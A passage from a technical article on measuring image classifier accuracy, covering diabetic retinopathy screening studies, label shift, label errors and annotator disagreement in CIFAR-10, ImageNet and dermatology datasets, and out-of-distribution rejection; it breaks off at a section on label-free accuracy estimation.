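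Human graders also reject photographs, at widely different rates. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, individual readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. The paper also cites evidence that half of the patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. A clinic therefore cannot safely send these patients home, and an evaluation that excludes them leaves out a group at unusually high risk.

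### The software against Thai retina specialists

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a prospective study at nine Thai primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. Patients got the software's result during their visit. Of 7,940 people considered, 7,651 took part. The study excluded people already diagnosed with severe disease, people who had had retinal surgery or laser treatment, and people whose eyes staff could not photograph.

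Regional retina specialists also read every image, as a safeguard. This allowed a comparison on photographs from the same clinics, with a further group of retina specialists providing the reference labels. For vision-threatening disease, the results were:

| | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive results that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

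Out of 1,000 patients with vision-threatening disease, the software would miss 86 and the specialists 152, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). This comparison is stronger evidence for the software than its laboratory results, because poor clinic photographs made the task harder for both the software and the specialists.

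The sensitivity of 91.4% has a 95% interval from 87.1% to 95.0%, which is about what the usual margin-of-error formula gives for 200 patients with the disease. The sensitivity, the specificity and the share of positive results that were correct together imply that about 16% of the patients behind these figures had the disease. In a group of 7,651, that would be about 1,200 people and the interval would be much narrower, so the reference graders presumably labelled only a sample. The published share of negative results that were correct, 95.5%, doesn't fit the other figures, which imply about 98%.

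The study referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because it counted ungradable images and poor eyesight as reasons for referral along with the disease. Its specificity of 95.4% therefore doesn't mean that few healthy people had to travel.

### Routine use in India

By 2025 the software, now named ARDA, had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. To check its performance, Brant and colleagues drew random samples about once a quarter from screenings between January 2019 and July 2023. This gave them one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded every photograph, and the study kept only those on which they reached a consensus.

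| Study | Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues, EyePACS-1, high sensitivity | Referable disease | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, Thailand | Vision-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Brant and colleagues, India | The same | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Brant and colleagues, India | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 97.0% | 96.4% |

The studies looked for different conditions, so the rows do not show a trend. Even the two rows for vision-threatening disease are not quite comparable, because the Indian study left out photographs on which the experts could not agree, and these are likely to be difficult for software too. Still, the Indian figures come from four and a half years of ordinary screening with three makes of camera, and they show no sign of the collapse in accuracy seen in some classifiers outside the laboratory.

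All four rows cover gradable photographs only. In India, ARDA rejected 20.9% of the photographs and the ophthalmologists 13.1%. ARDA's developers set the check strictly on purpose, to give the disease classifier better pictures. The screening programme referred anyone with an ungradable eye, at least moderate retinopathy or macular edema. Leaving out macular edema, the published counts show how much the ungradable photographs added:

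| | ARDA | Ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable for retinopathy | 947 | 596 |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 674 | 557 |
| Total | 1,621 (36%) | 1,153 (25%) |

ARDA could not grade more than half of its 1,621 photographs with a reason for referral. Not every ungradable photograph led to a referral, because staff could take up to three pictures of each eye and then widen the pupil with drops. But the table shows why a specificity above 96% is little help in estimating how many people a programme refers.

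Rejections also affect the sensitivity figure. The ophthalmologists found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 photographs, and ARDA graded four of them as only moderate. With four misses, a sensitivity of 97.0% implies a total of about 134 photographs, so ARDA must have rejected roughly a dozen of the 146. It gave the right severity for about 130, or 89% of the 146. All of these patients were still referred, because moderate disease and ungradable photographs were both grounds for referral. Sensitivity was therefore 100% for referral, and for diagnosis it was 97% without the rejected photographs or 89% with them.

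Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. The figure is approximate because they applied the 3.7% rate among gradable photographs to everyone screened. It also doesn't show how many of these people doctors would have found without the programme. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, notes that most evidence on screening software measures diagnostic accuracy, and that few trials have followed what happens to patients.

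Google's results do not hold for every screening system. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several systems on Indian patients and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. The most accurate system, at 88.4%, had a sensitivity of 68.3%, so it missed almost a third of the people with the disease.

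### When fewer patients have the disease

Clinics also differ in how many of their patients are ill. A hospital eye department sees more retinopathy than a family doctor. If diseased and healthy eyes look the same in both places and only their frequencies differ, the difference is a label shift. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, because each describes one class by itself. Accuracy and the share of positive results that are correct both change. With π for the share of patients who have the disease,

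accuracy = sensitivity · π + specificity · (1 − π)

correct share of positives = sensitivity · π / ( sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π) )

Take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and use it on 10,000 people:

| | 30% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 2,700 | 450 |
| Ill, test negative | 300 | 50 |
| Healthy, test positive | 350 | 475 |
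| Healthy, test negative | 6,650 | 9,025 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.75% |
| Positive results that are correct | 88.5% | 48.6% |

Accuracy rises because the test is better at recognising healthy people, who make up more of the second group. But a positive result, nearly reliable in the first group, is wrong more often than right in the second. A program that called everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time in the second group, more often than the real test, but would find nobody who was ill.

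When a disease is rare, many positive results can be false even if a system's specificity is high. In a trial at a doctors' practice in Western Australia, another retinal screening system with a specificity of 92% flagged 17 of 193 patients, but only two of the 17 had the disease (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2018). ARDA's positive results for severe or proliferative retinopathy were correct 50.7% of the time, at a prevalence of 3.7%.

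Such numbers can be acceptable for screening. A positive ARDA result raises the chance of severe disease about 14-fold, and the next step is an eye examination, which is a small burden compared with the benefit of finding someone at risk of going blind. The burden is greater where specialists are scarce.

Ungradable photographs make the problem worse. Suppose the test in the table rejects 20% of photographs, equally often for ill and healthy people, and the clinic refers everyone whose photograph is rejected. Of the 500 ill people among 10,000, the clinic refers 100 because of a rejected photograph and 360 because of a positive result. Of the 9,500 healthy people, it refers 1,900 because of a rejected photograph and 380 because of a positive result. The total is 2,740 referrals, compared with 925 in the table. They include ten more ill people, but only 16.8% of those referred have the disease.

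### Correcting for known class frequencies

If the class frequencies in use are known, a developer can correct for label shift without new training. Let p(y) be the frequency of class y in the original data and q(y) its frequency in use. For a test set, the corrected accuracy is

accuracy in use = Σ q(y) · R(y)

where R(y) is the share of test images of class y that the classifier labels correctly. This is the same as giving each test image the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

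Bayes' rule also gives a correction for the classifier's probabilities:

1. In the original data, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y), so p(x | y) is proportional to p(y | x)/p(y).
2. Under label shift, p(x | y) is the same in use. The new probability is therefore proportional to p(x | y) · q(y), or to p(y | x) · q(y)/p(y).
3. Dividing by the sum over all classes makes the new probabilities add up to one:

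q(y | x) = w(y) · p(y | x) / Σⱼ w(j) · p(j | x)

Gulshan and colleagues deliberately included extra abnormal images in their development set, where 28.1% of images showed referable disease, compared with 7.8% in EyePACS-1. The weights that correct a classifier's probabilities for this difference are 0.078/0.281 = 0.28 for referable disease and 0.922/0.719 = 1.28 for its absence. If a classifier trained at the 28.1% frequency gives a photograph a 50% chance of referable disease, the corrected chance is 0.28/(0.28 + 1.28), or about 18%.

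The formula assumes that the original probabilities were accurate. With two classes, it leaves the ranking of the photographs unchanged, so it can't improve the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. It does make the probabilities meaningful again, which helps in choosing a threshold.

The two data sets also show how the label-shift assumption can fail. Mild retinopathy, which does not count as referable, made up roughly 36% of the non-referable development images but only 10% of those in EyePACS-1, so the non-referable class looked different in the two sets. Treating all five grades as separate classes would deal with this, but reweighting classes cannot correct for room lighting or blurred images.

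Often a clinic doesn't know how many of its patients are ill. It can estimate this from r, the share of results that are positive:

π = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the second column of the worked example, r is 9.25%, and the formula correctly returns 5%. But it uses a sensitivity and specificity measured elsewhere. If poor photographs had lowered the specificity at this clinic to 90%, 14% of results would be positive, and the formula would give a prevalence of 10.6%, about twice the true value.

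## CIFAR-10's wrong labels and the images people disagree on

Brant and colleagues scored the retinal software only on photographs for which three ophthalmologists could agree on a label. The photographs they left out had no settled label, which is a different fault from having a wrong one. CIFAR-10 is useful for telling the two faults apart because researchers have collected about fifty new labels for every image in its test set.

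CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. Its makers searched the internet for each class name and had people remove the images that did not match, so the labels began as search terms, like ImageNet's.

Wrong labels and ambiguous images both break the clean-data assumption. Suppose many careful people label the same image. If nearly everyone chooses "cat" and the dataset records "frog", the label is wrong and can be corrected. If 55% choose "cat" and 45% choose "dog", the image is ambiguous, and switching the label wouldn't fix the problem. The animal was either a cat or a dog, but 1,024 pixels may not be enough to tell which.

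### Confident learning on eight images

Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that uses a classifier to find the labels most worth checking. It requires only the recorded label and the classifier's softmax values for each image. The classifier must not have been trained on the image it is predicting, so researchers usually split the data into parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the others.

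Take four images labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog". The small remainder of each softmax total goes to the other eight classes.

| Image | Recorded label | Softmax value, cat | Softmax value, dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | Cat |
| B | Cat | 0.75 | 0.20 | Cat |
| C | Cat | 0.65 | 0.30 | Cat |
| D | Cat | 0.10 | 0.85 | Dog |
| E | Dog | 0.03 | 0.95 | Dog |
| F | Dog | 0.05 | 0.90 | Dog |
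| G | Dog | 0.40 | 0.55 | Neither |
| H | Dog | 0.50 | 0.40 | Neither |

1. Each class gets a threshold, which is the average softmax value of that class over the images with that label. For "cat" it is (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.10)/4 = 0.60, and for "dog" it is 0.70.
2. An image counts towards a class if its softmax value for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, the highest value decides. Images G and H reach neither threshold, so they do not count.
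3. Of the images labelled "cat", three count as cats and one as a dog. Of those labelled "dog", none counts as a cat and two count as dogs.
4. The method scales each of these two rows up to the number of images with that label, so the two dogs become four. Dividing by eight gives an estimate of how recorded and true labels occur together. The only mismatch is "labelled cat, really dog", with an estimated share of 1/8.
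5. One wrong label in eight means one image to flag. The method ranks the images by the softmax value of the recorded label minus the highest other value, and flags the lowest. Image D has a difference of −0.75 and image H has −0.10, so it flags D.

A simpler rule would flag every image whose top class differs from its label, including H. The thresholds allow for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others. They also make the method tolerant of inaccurate softmax values, since it only checks whether a value reaches its threshold. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones.

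One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is doubtful for tiny pictures, because a blurred cat is surely more likely to be labeled "dog" than a sharp one. The classifier was also trained on labels made in the same way as the ones it is used to check. If it has learned a common mistake, its prediction will match the wrong label, and the method won't flag the image.

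### Error rates in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) used confident learning to look for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each suspected error. They saw example pictures of the recorded class and the class the classifier suggested, and chose the recorded label, the suggested one, both or neither. An image's recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

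| Dataset | Suspects checked | Errors confirmed | Of these, majority for the suggested label | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 10 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 18 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 318 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 2,360 | 458 | 221 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet-1k | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 1,047 | 10.12% |
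| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 22 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 302 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | Not given | 1.35% |

The average rate is 3.3%. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the suspected errors, so the rates are extrapolated.

The 54 errors in the CIFAR-10 row include both wrong labels and ambiguous images. Most workers preferred the suggested label for 18 of them and chose "neither" for four. These 22 images, or 0.22% of the test set, are probably mislabeled. No answer won a majority for the other 32, so they look more like ambiguous images.

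The rates also leave out errors that the classifier did not flag. To estimate their number, experts reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged ImageNet image per class, spending 13 times as long on each as the workers had. They found a fault in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the validation images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true error rate is closer to 20% than to 6%.

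That estimate overstates the rate of wrong labels. In more than half of the faulty unflagged images, both the recorded and the suggested class were present, so the recorded label was valid. Excluding such images from both groups gives a rate of about 9%, closer to Volkov and colleagues' 12%.

Corrected labels contain mistakes too. Kisel and colleagues compared several projects that had relabelled ImageNet. In the validation set, 57% of the images had been reviewed by more than one project, but the projects gave identical labels for only 33%.

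### How wrong labels change measured accuracy

Let a be the classifier's true accuracy, e the share of test labels that are wrong, and q the chance that a wrong prediction matches a wrong label on the same image. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes, there are four cases:

| Prediction | Label | Probability | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | a(1 − e) | 1 |
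| Right | Wrong | ae | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − a)(1 − e) | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − a)e | q |

Adding up the matches gives

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq

With a = 0.95, e = 0.05 and q = 0, measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and nearly half of the classifier's apparent errors are errors in the labels. Raising q to 1 increases measured accuracy only to 90.5%, because the classifier and the label are both wrong on just 0.25% of the images.

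The effect is much smaller on CIFAR-10, but so is the room for improvement. If 0.54% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 99.46%. A classifier that scores 99% has 100 apparent errors, and up to about half of them could be due to wrong labels.

For two classifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and the same q, the formula gives

measured difference = (a₁ − a₂)(1 − e − eq)

As long as e(1 + q) is less than one, wrong labels shrink the difference but do not reverse the order.

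Independence is the weak point. A classifier that has learned the labellers' mistakes will repeat many of them on the test set. Let b be its accuracy on correctly labelled images and r the share of wrongly labelled images on which it repeats the recorded label. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e)b + er

The first formula assumes that r is (1 − a)q, which can never exceed the classifier's true error rate. But EVA-02, which is 91.4% accurate on ImageNet's corrected labels, repeated the original label on at least about a third of the images where that label is wrong. If its errors were independent of the labeling errors, it would have done so on at most about 9% of them.

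Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong, classifier A has learned most of the labellers' mistakes, and classifier B has not:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled images | 95% | 94% |
| Repeats the wrong label | 80% | 10% |
| Gives the true class despite the wrong label | 20% | 85% |
| Measured accuracy | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| True accuracy | 91.3% | 93.6% |

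A's measured accuracy is 4.5 points higher than B's, although B's true accuracy is 2.3 points higher. A's measured accuracy is also higher than its own true accuracy, which under the first formula could happen only with a much less accurate classifier.

### When correction changes the ranking

Northcutt and colleagues looked for such reversals among 34 ImageNet classifiers and 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers. On the full test sets, correcting or removing the wrong labels left the rankings essentially unchanged. The rankings did change when they scored the classifiers only on the images that had received a new label:

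| Classifier | Images | Matches the original label | Matches the corrected label | Rank, original to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1,428 (ImageNet) | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 to 29 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,428 (ImageNet) | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 to 1 |
| VGG-19 | 18 (CIFAR-10) | 50.0% | 38.9% | 2 to 11 |
| VGG-11 | 18 (CIFAR-10) | 27.8% | 66.7% | 11 to 1 |

On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 got 12 of the 18 images right and VGG-19 got seven, but 18 images are too few to rank the two networks. On ImageNet, where the comparison used far more images, NASNet-large, one of the most accurate networks overall, repeated the wrong label three times as often as the much smaller ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the systematic errors in the training labels more closely, or that developers chose newer designs partly for their scores on the faulty test labels. They did not test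 which explanation is right.

A third explanation is that the suspect images and their suggested new labels were chosen using a ResNet-50's predictions, which could favour networks that make similar predictions. The ResNet-50 distributed with the software library PyTorch came second, but the one from another library, Keras, came 28th. Size can't explain that difference, and the two SqueezeNets, though far smaller than ResNet-18, came 32nd and 33rd.

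To see how common wrong labels must be before they affect the overall ranking, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random. With N for the share of the remaining images that had received a new label,

corrected accuracy = N · (accuracy on relabelled images) + (1 − N) · (accuracy on the rest)

If one classifier leads by d₁ points on the relabelled images and trails by d₂ points on the rest, it moves ahead overall when N, the share of relabelled images in the test set, exceeds d₂/(d₁ + d₂). ResNet-18 reportedly overtakes ResNet-50 when this share reaches 9%, compared with 2.9% in the original test set.

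By the same formula, a crossing at 9% means this ResNet-50 led by at most about 1.5 points on the remaining images. The PyTorch ResNet-50 usually leads ResNet-18 by about 6 points but trails it by 8.7 points on the relabelled images, so the crossing would come at roughly 40%. Wrong labels can reverse a ranking, but 9% is not a general threshold.

### Wrong labels in the training set

The same labelling errors can do little harm in the training set and a lot in the test set. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Of all the pictures that clearly show a cat, 60% then have the label "cat" and about 4.4% have each of the other labels. The best softmax values under the training loss are again these shares, so "cat" still has the highest value and the prediction is right. With k classes, this holds as long as

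1 − e > e/(k − 1)

which means an error rate below 90% for ten classes. If 40% of the test labels are wrong in the same way, however, a perfect classifier scores only 60%.

Real networks tolerate wrong training labels less well than this calculation suggests, because they train on a limited number of images and can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. Systematic errors, such as ImageNet's tigers labelled "tiger cat", are worse because a network tends to learn them.

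In the paper that introduced confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues randomly changed up to 70% of CIFAR-10's training labels and left the test set unaltered. They removed the examples whose labels the method flagged, trained on the rest, and reported better accuracy than seven other methods for learning from faulty labels. The experiment favoured their method because the artificial errors depended only on the true class, as the method assumes.

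When the budget is limited, the 2021 study recommends getting good test labels, even at the expense of the training labels. Without good test labels, a developer cannot measure how much harm the training errors did. The study notes that the best way to divide the budget is still an open question.

### Fifty answers for each image

Relabelling can fix a wrong label, but for an ambiguous image it makes more sense to record the disagreement. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. Each of the 2,571 participants sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, arranged in shuffled order around the picture. About every twentieth trial used an obvious image to check attention. CIFAR-10's low resolution was an advantage,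 because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of objects in clearly separate classes.

The shares of the answers can replace the single label in training. The loss for an image x becomes

loss = − Σ p(c | x) · log(softmax value of class c)

If 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", the best softmax values are then 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs in both ways. They had human answers only for the test set, so they trained on 9,000 test images at a time and tested on the 50,000 training images. Training on the human answers improved every network on every test set. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on the 50,000 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet pictures of related but different things, such as zebras for the class "horse" and gazelles for "deer".

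Training on human answers improved the networks' confidence more than their accuracy. It made them much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their average loss on the 50,000 images, scored against the single labels, fell from 0.7 to 0.5.

The gains are real but small for the effort. The comparison used the same images for both kinds of training, so it doesn't show whether fifty judgements of one image help more than one judgement of each of fifty images. The networks also trained on far fewer images than CIFAR-10 normally provides, and the benefit might shrink with more images.

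CIFAR-10H can also show whether confident learning finds ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors that the method flags on CIFAR-10 with the images people were uncertain about, and found that they did not match well. The images a classifier is unsure about can differ from the ones that divide people.

### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement limits how high a classifier can score. Suppose the dataset records the answer of one randomly chosen annotator for each image.

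1. A classifier that predicts class c for image x matches the recorded label with probability p(c | x).
2. The best choice is therefore the most popular class, which matches with probability max p(c | x).
3. Averaging over the n test images gives the highest expected score of any classifier that sees only the images:

ceiling = (1/n) · Σ max over c of p(c | xᵢ)

The ceiling is the average share of annotators who chose the most popular class. It is higher than the agreement between two randomly chosen annotators, who give the same answer with probability Σ p(c | x)²:

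| Human answers | Ceiling | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% cat | 100% | 100% |
| 90% cat, 10% dog | 90% | 82% |
| 55% cat, 45% dog | 55% | 50.5% |
| Average of the three images | 81.7% | 77.5% |

A classifier could score 81.7% on these three kinds of image, against 77.5% for a typical person, just by predicting the most popular answer. Its higher score would not show that it recognised the animals better than people do.

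*A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) reports a suggestion that agreement among experienced dermatologists could serve as an upper bound on the performance of software that outlines skin lesions. If this agreement is measured between pairs of experts, the bound is slightly too low, for the reason shown in the table.

Published votes from a study of tissue samples allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens differentiating cutaneous high-grade squamous proliferations*, six specialists decided whether each of 73 samples showed a skin cancer or a wart. They all agreed on 43 samples and split three to three on five. The remaining 25 must have split five to one or four to two, which puts the ceiling between 85% and 91%. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because with only six votes, chance tends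 to inflate the larger share.

On four of the samples, most of the specialists saw a wart where the reference label was cancer. Those labels may be wrong, or the cancers may have looked like warts.

Using a majority vote as the label raises the maximum accuracy a classifier can reach, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. If 55% of people would call an image a cat, the majority of five annotators will choose "cat" 59% of the time, and the majority of 51 will choose it 76% of the time. Enough annotators would reliably identify the more popular answer, but that answer could still be the wrong animal.

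### Skin conditions without a settled diagnosis

Disagreement among labelers is common in dermatology, where the right answer matters more than it does in CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied a dataset with 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists looked at the photographs of each case and ranked possible diagnoses. The usual way to get one label is to give each condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, add the weights across dermatologists and choose the condition with the highest total.

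In one case reviewed by six dermatologists, hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, came first on two of their lists, tied for first on another and came second on a fourth. If tied conditions each get the full weight of their place, hemangioma totals 3.5 and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, totals 3.33. The label would be "hemangioma" and would not show how close the two were.

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with many plausible ones. For each case, a statistical model generates, say, 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all compatible with the dermatologists' rankings. A classifier's score on a case is the share of these sets whose most likely condition is among the classifier's top three predictions. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the average score over all cases. A related measure, annotation certainty, is the largest share of sets with the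 same most likely condition.

In the example, one classifier listed hemangioma but not melanoma, and another listed both. If the label were "hemangioma", both would be right. But under two statistical models, the first classifier's adjusted scores were 70% and 52%, while the second's were 100% and 99%.

At least a quarter of the cases in the test set had an annotation certainty well below 100%. Top-3 accuracy varied by up to 4 points between the most and least favourable sets of probabilities, and scoring against a single label usually overestimated this accuracy. When the classifiers had to name exactly the two or three most likely conditions, their accuracy fell sharply and their ranking changed. Grouping the conditions into three levels of risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases remained unclear.

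Four points is a large variation for this test set. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports a top-3 accuracy of 72.6% on its 1,949 cases. The ordinary margin of error for that figure is 2 points either way, so uncertainty about the labels is about as large as uncertainty from sampling, and the margin covers only the sampling.

The size of the adjustment depends on how much one trusts the dermatologists. The statistical models have a parameter for this trust that the data don't determine, so Stutz and colleagues tried a range of values. With complete trust, certainty is 100% and the adjusted accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy. Certainty also rises with the number of annotators, even when they disagree about an image. This may partly explain why Stutz and colleagues found only 178 images in CIFAR-10H (1.8% of the test set) with a certainty below 99%.

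Disagreement also affects comparisons between software and doctors. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, give top-3 accuracy according to how many of a panel of three dermatologists agreed:

| Panel | Software, first dataset | Dermatologists, first dataset | Software, second dataset | Dermatologists, second dataset |
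|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 72.9% |

In the first dataset, the dermatologists outscored the software by 10 points on the clear cases but not at all on the disputed ones, so a test of only disputed cases would have shown no difference between them. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the stronger claim that when the right answer is uncertain enough, even an expert and a random labeller may score the same. This is true if the answers are spread evenly over all the options. But if they are divided between two conditions out of 419, an expert who names one of the two still does far better than chance. In the second dataset, the dermatologists kept an 11-point lead on the disputed cases.

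Low agreement with a label can also mean that the label is wrong. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined magnified skin images that neural networks consistently misclassified. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Dermatologists' agreement with the labels was 0.61 on ordinary images and 0.08 on the misclassified ones. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the images' inherent difficulty. But the dermatologists' agreement with each other fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. Although the two measures are not strictly comparable, this suggests that the dermatologists sometimes agreed on a diagnosis other than the recorded one, either because the label was wrong or because the image misled them all in the same way.

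Expert review can solve part of the problem. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find suspicious images in six dermatology datasets and had several dermatologists confirm the faults. The researchers removed irrelevant images and near-duplicates and estimated the share of wrong labels. Ambiguous cases need different treatment because removing them would make the test easier than clinical work.

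The selection of cases can also make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the images good enough to grade in 318 cases, but each dermatologist's separate diagnoses could be reliably reconstructed from the public data in only 78 of those. The dermatologists had listed more possible conditions and been less confident in these 78 cases than in the 240 excluded ones, so scores on the 78 may understate how well both the software and the dermatologists would do on all 318.

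## What an accuracy figure says about a deployed classifier

A deployed classifier can receive a mix of blurred photographs, objects outside its classes, and pictures with disputed labels. A developer who can estimate how common the blurred photographs and outside objects are can calculate how far accuracy in use may fall below test accuracy.

### Accuracy in use

Let u be the share of incoming images that show no listed class, and a the share of the other images that the classifier labels correctly under the conditions of use. A classifier that never rejects an image is wrong on every unlisted one, so

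accuracy in use = (1 − u) · a

Suppose a classifier has a test accuracy of 90%. In deployment, distribution shift lowers its accuracy on images from the listed classes to 82%, and 10% of the images it receives belong to none of those classes, so it misclassifies all of them. Its accuracy in deployment is then 0.9 × 0.82, or 73.8%. The shift lowers accuracy by 8 points, and the unlisted images lower it by another 8.2.

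A classifier with a detector can also be right by rejecting an unlisted-class image. If the detector accepts a share t of the listed-class images and a share f of the unlisted ones (f is the FPR@95 when t is 95%), then

accuracy in use = (1 − u) · t · a + u · (1 − f)

EVA-02's FPR@95 was 65% on the hard unlisted images of Fi-ImageNet-1k and about 17% on NINCO. With those two error rates, 1,000 incoming images divide as follows:

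| | No detector | Accepts 65% of unlisted images | Accepts 17% of unlisted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed class, right label | 738 | 701 | 701 |
| Listed class, wrong label | 162 | 154 | 154 |
| Listed class, rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Unlisted, given a label | 100 | 65 | 17 |
| Unlisted, rejected | 0 | 35 | 83 |
| Accuracy in use | 73.8% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| Share of accepted images with the right label | 73.8% | 76.2% | 80.4% |

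The weaker detector slightly lowers accuracy, because it rejects 37 images that the classifier would have labelled correctly and only 35 unlisted ones. A detector raises accuracy when

u · (1 − f) > (1 − u) · (1 − t) · a

In this example, that requires more than 10.5% unlisted images for the weaker detector and more than 4.7% for the stronger one.

The formula multiplies t by a, so it assumes that the detector rejects images the classifier would get right as often as images it would get wrong. This is often too pessimistic for softmax-based scores, because classifiers also tend to mislabel images with a low top softmax value. With the weaker detector, accuracy would be 77.3% if the classifier would have mislabelled all 45 rejected listed-class images, and 72.8% if it would have labelled them all correctly.

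The shift can also change the 95% acceptance rate. If that rate fell to 80%, roughly as it did with the poor photographs in the Thai clinics, accuracy would be 67.3% even with the stronger detector, well below the result with no detector.

Standard tests measure labelling errors and rejection errors separately. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, points out that a model could do very well on rejection measures such as FPR@95 while giving random labels to every image it accepts. Developers usually measure accuracy with rejection switched off, so an accuracy figure doesn't show how well the model rejects images it shouldn't label.

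Spratling's measure counts a rejection as correct if the classifier would have mislabelled the image, even when the image shows a listed class. The weaker detector in the example would score 74.4% by that rule instead of 73.6%. He averages the scores over five kinds of test data, two of which contain only unlisted objects or meaningless patterns. This average is reasonable for comparing classifiers' general robustness, but it gives unlisted images two-fifths of the weight, whatever their share in deployment.

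### When errors differ in cost

Overall accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose a person checks each rejected image, and a wrong label is ten times as bad as a check. Without a detector, the 262 wrong labels are as bad as 2,620 checks. With the weaker detector, the 219 wrong labels and 80 checks are together as bad as about 2,270 checks. The detector lowers accuracy by 0.2 points but cuts this total by 13%. It is worth using whenever a wrong label is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a check.

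Wrong labels also differ in cost from each other, as missed cases and false alarms do in eye screening. The general measure is

expected cost = Σ P(true class y, response r) · C(y, r)

where a response is either a label or a rejection, and C(y, r) is the cost of giving response r to an image of class y. Accuracy is the special case in which every error costs the same. A user with other costs needs to know how often each kind of error occurs, which one overall percentage can't tell them.

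### Estimating accuracy without labels

The formulas need a value for *a*, but images in deployment arrive without labels. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from the classifier's outputs alone.

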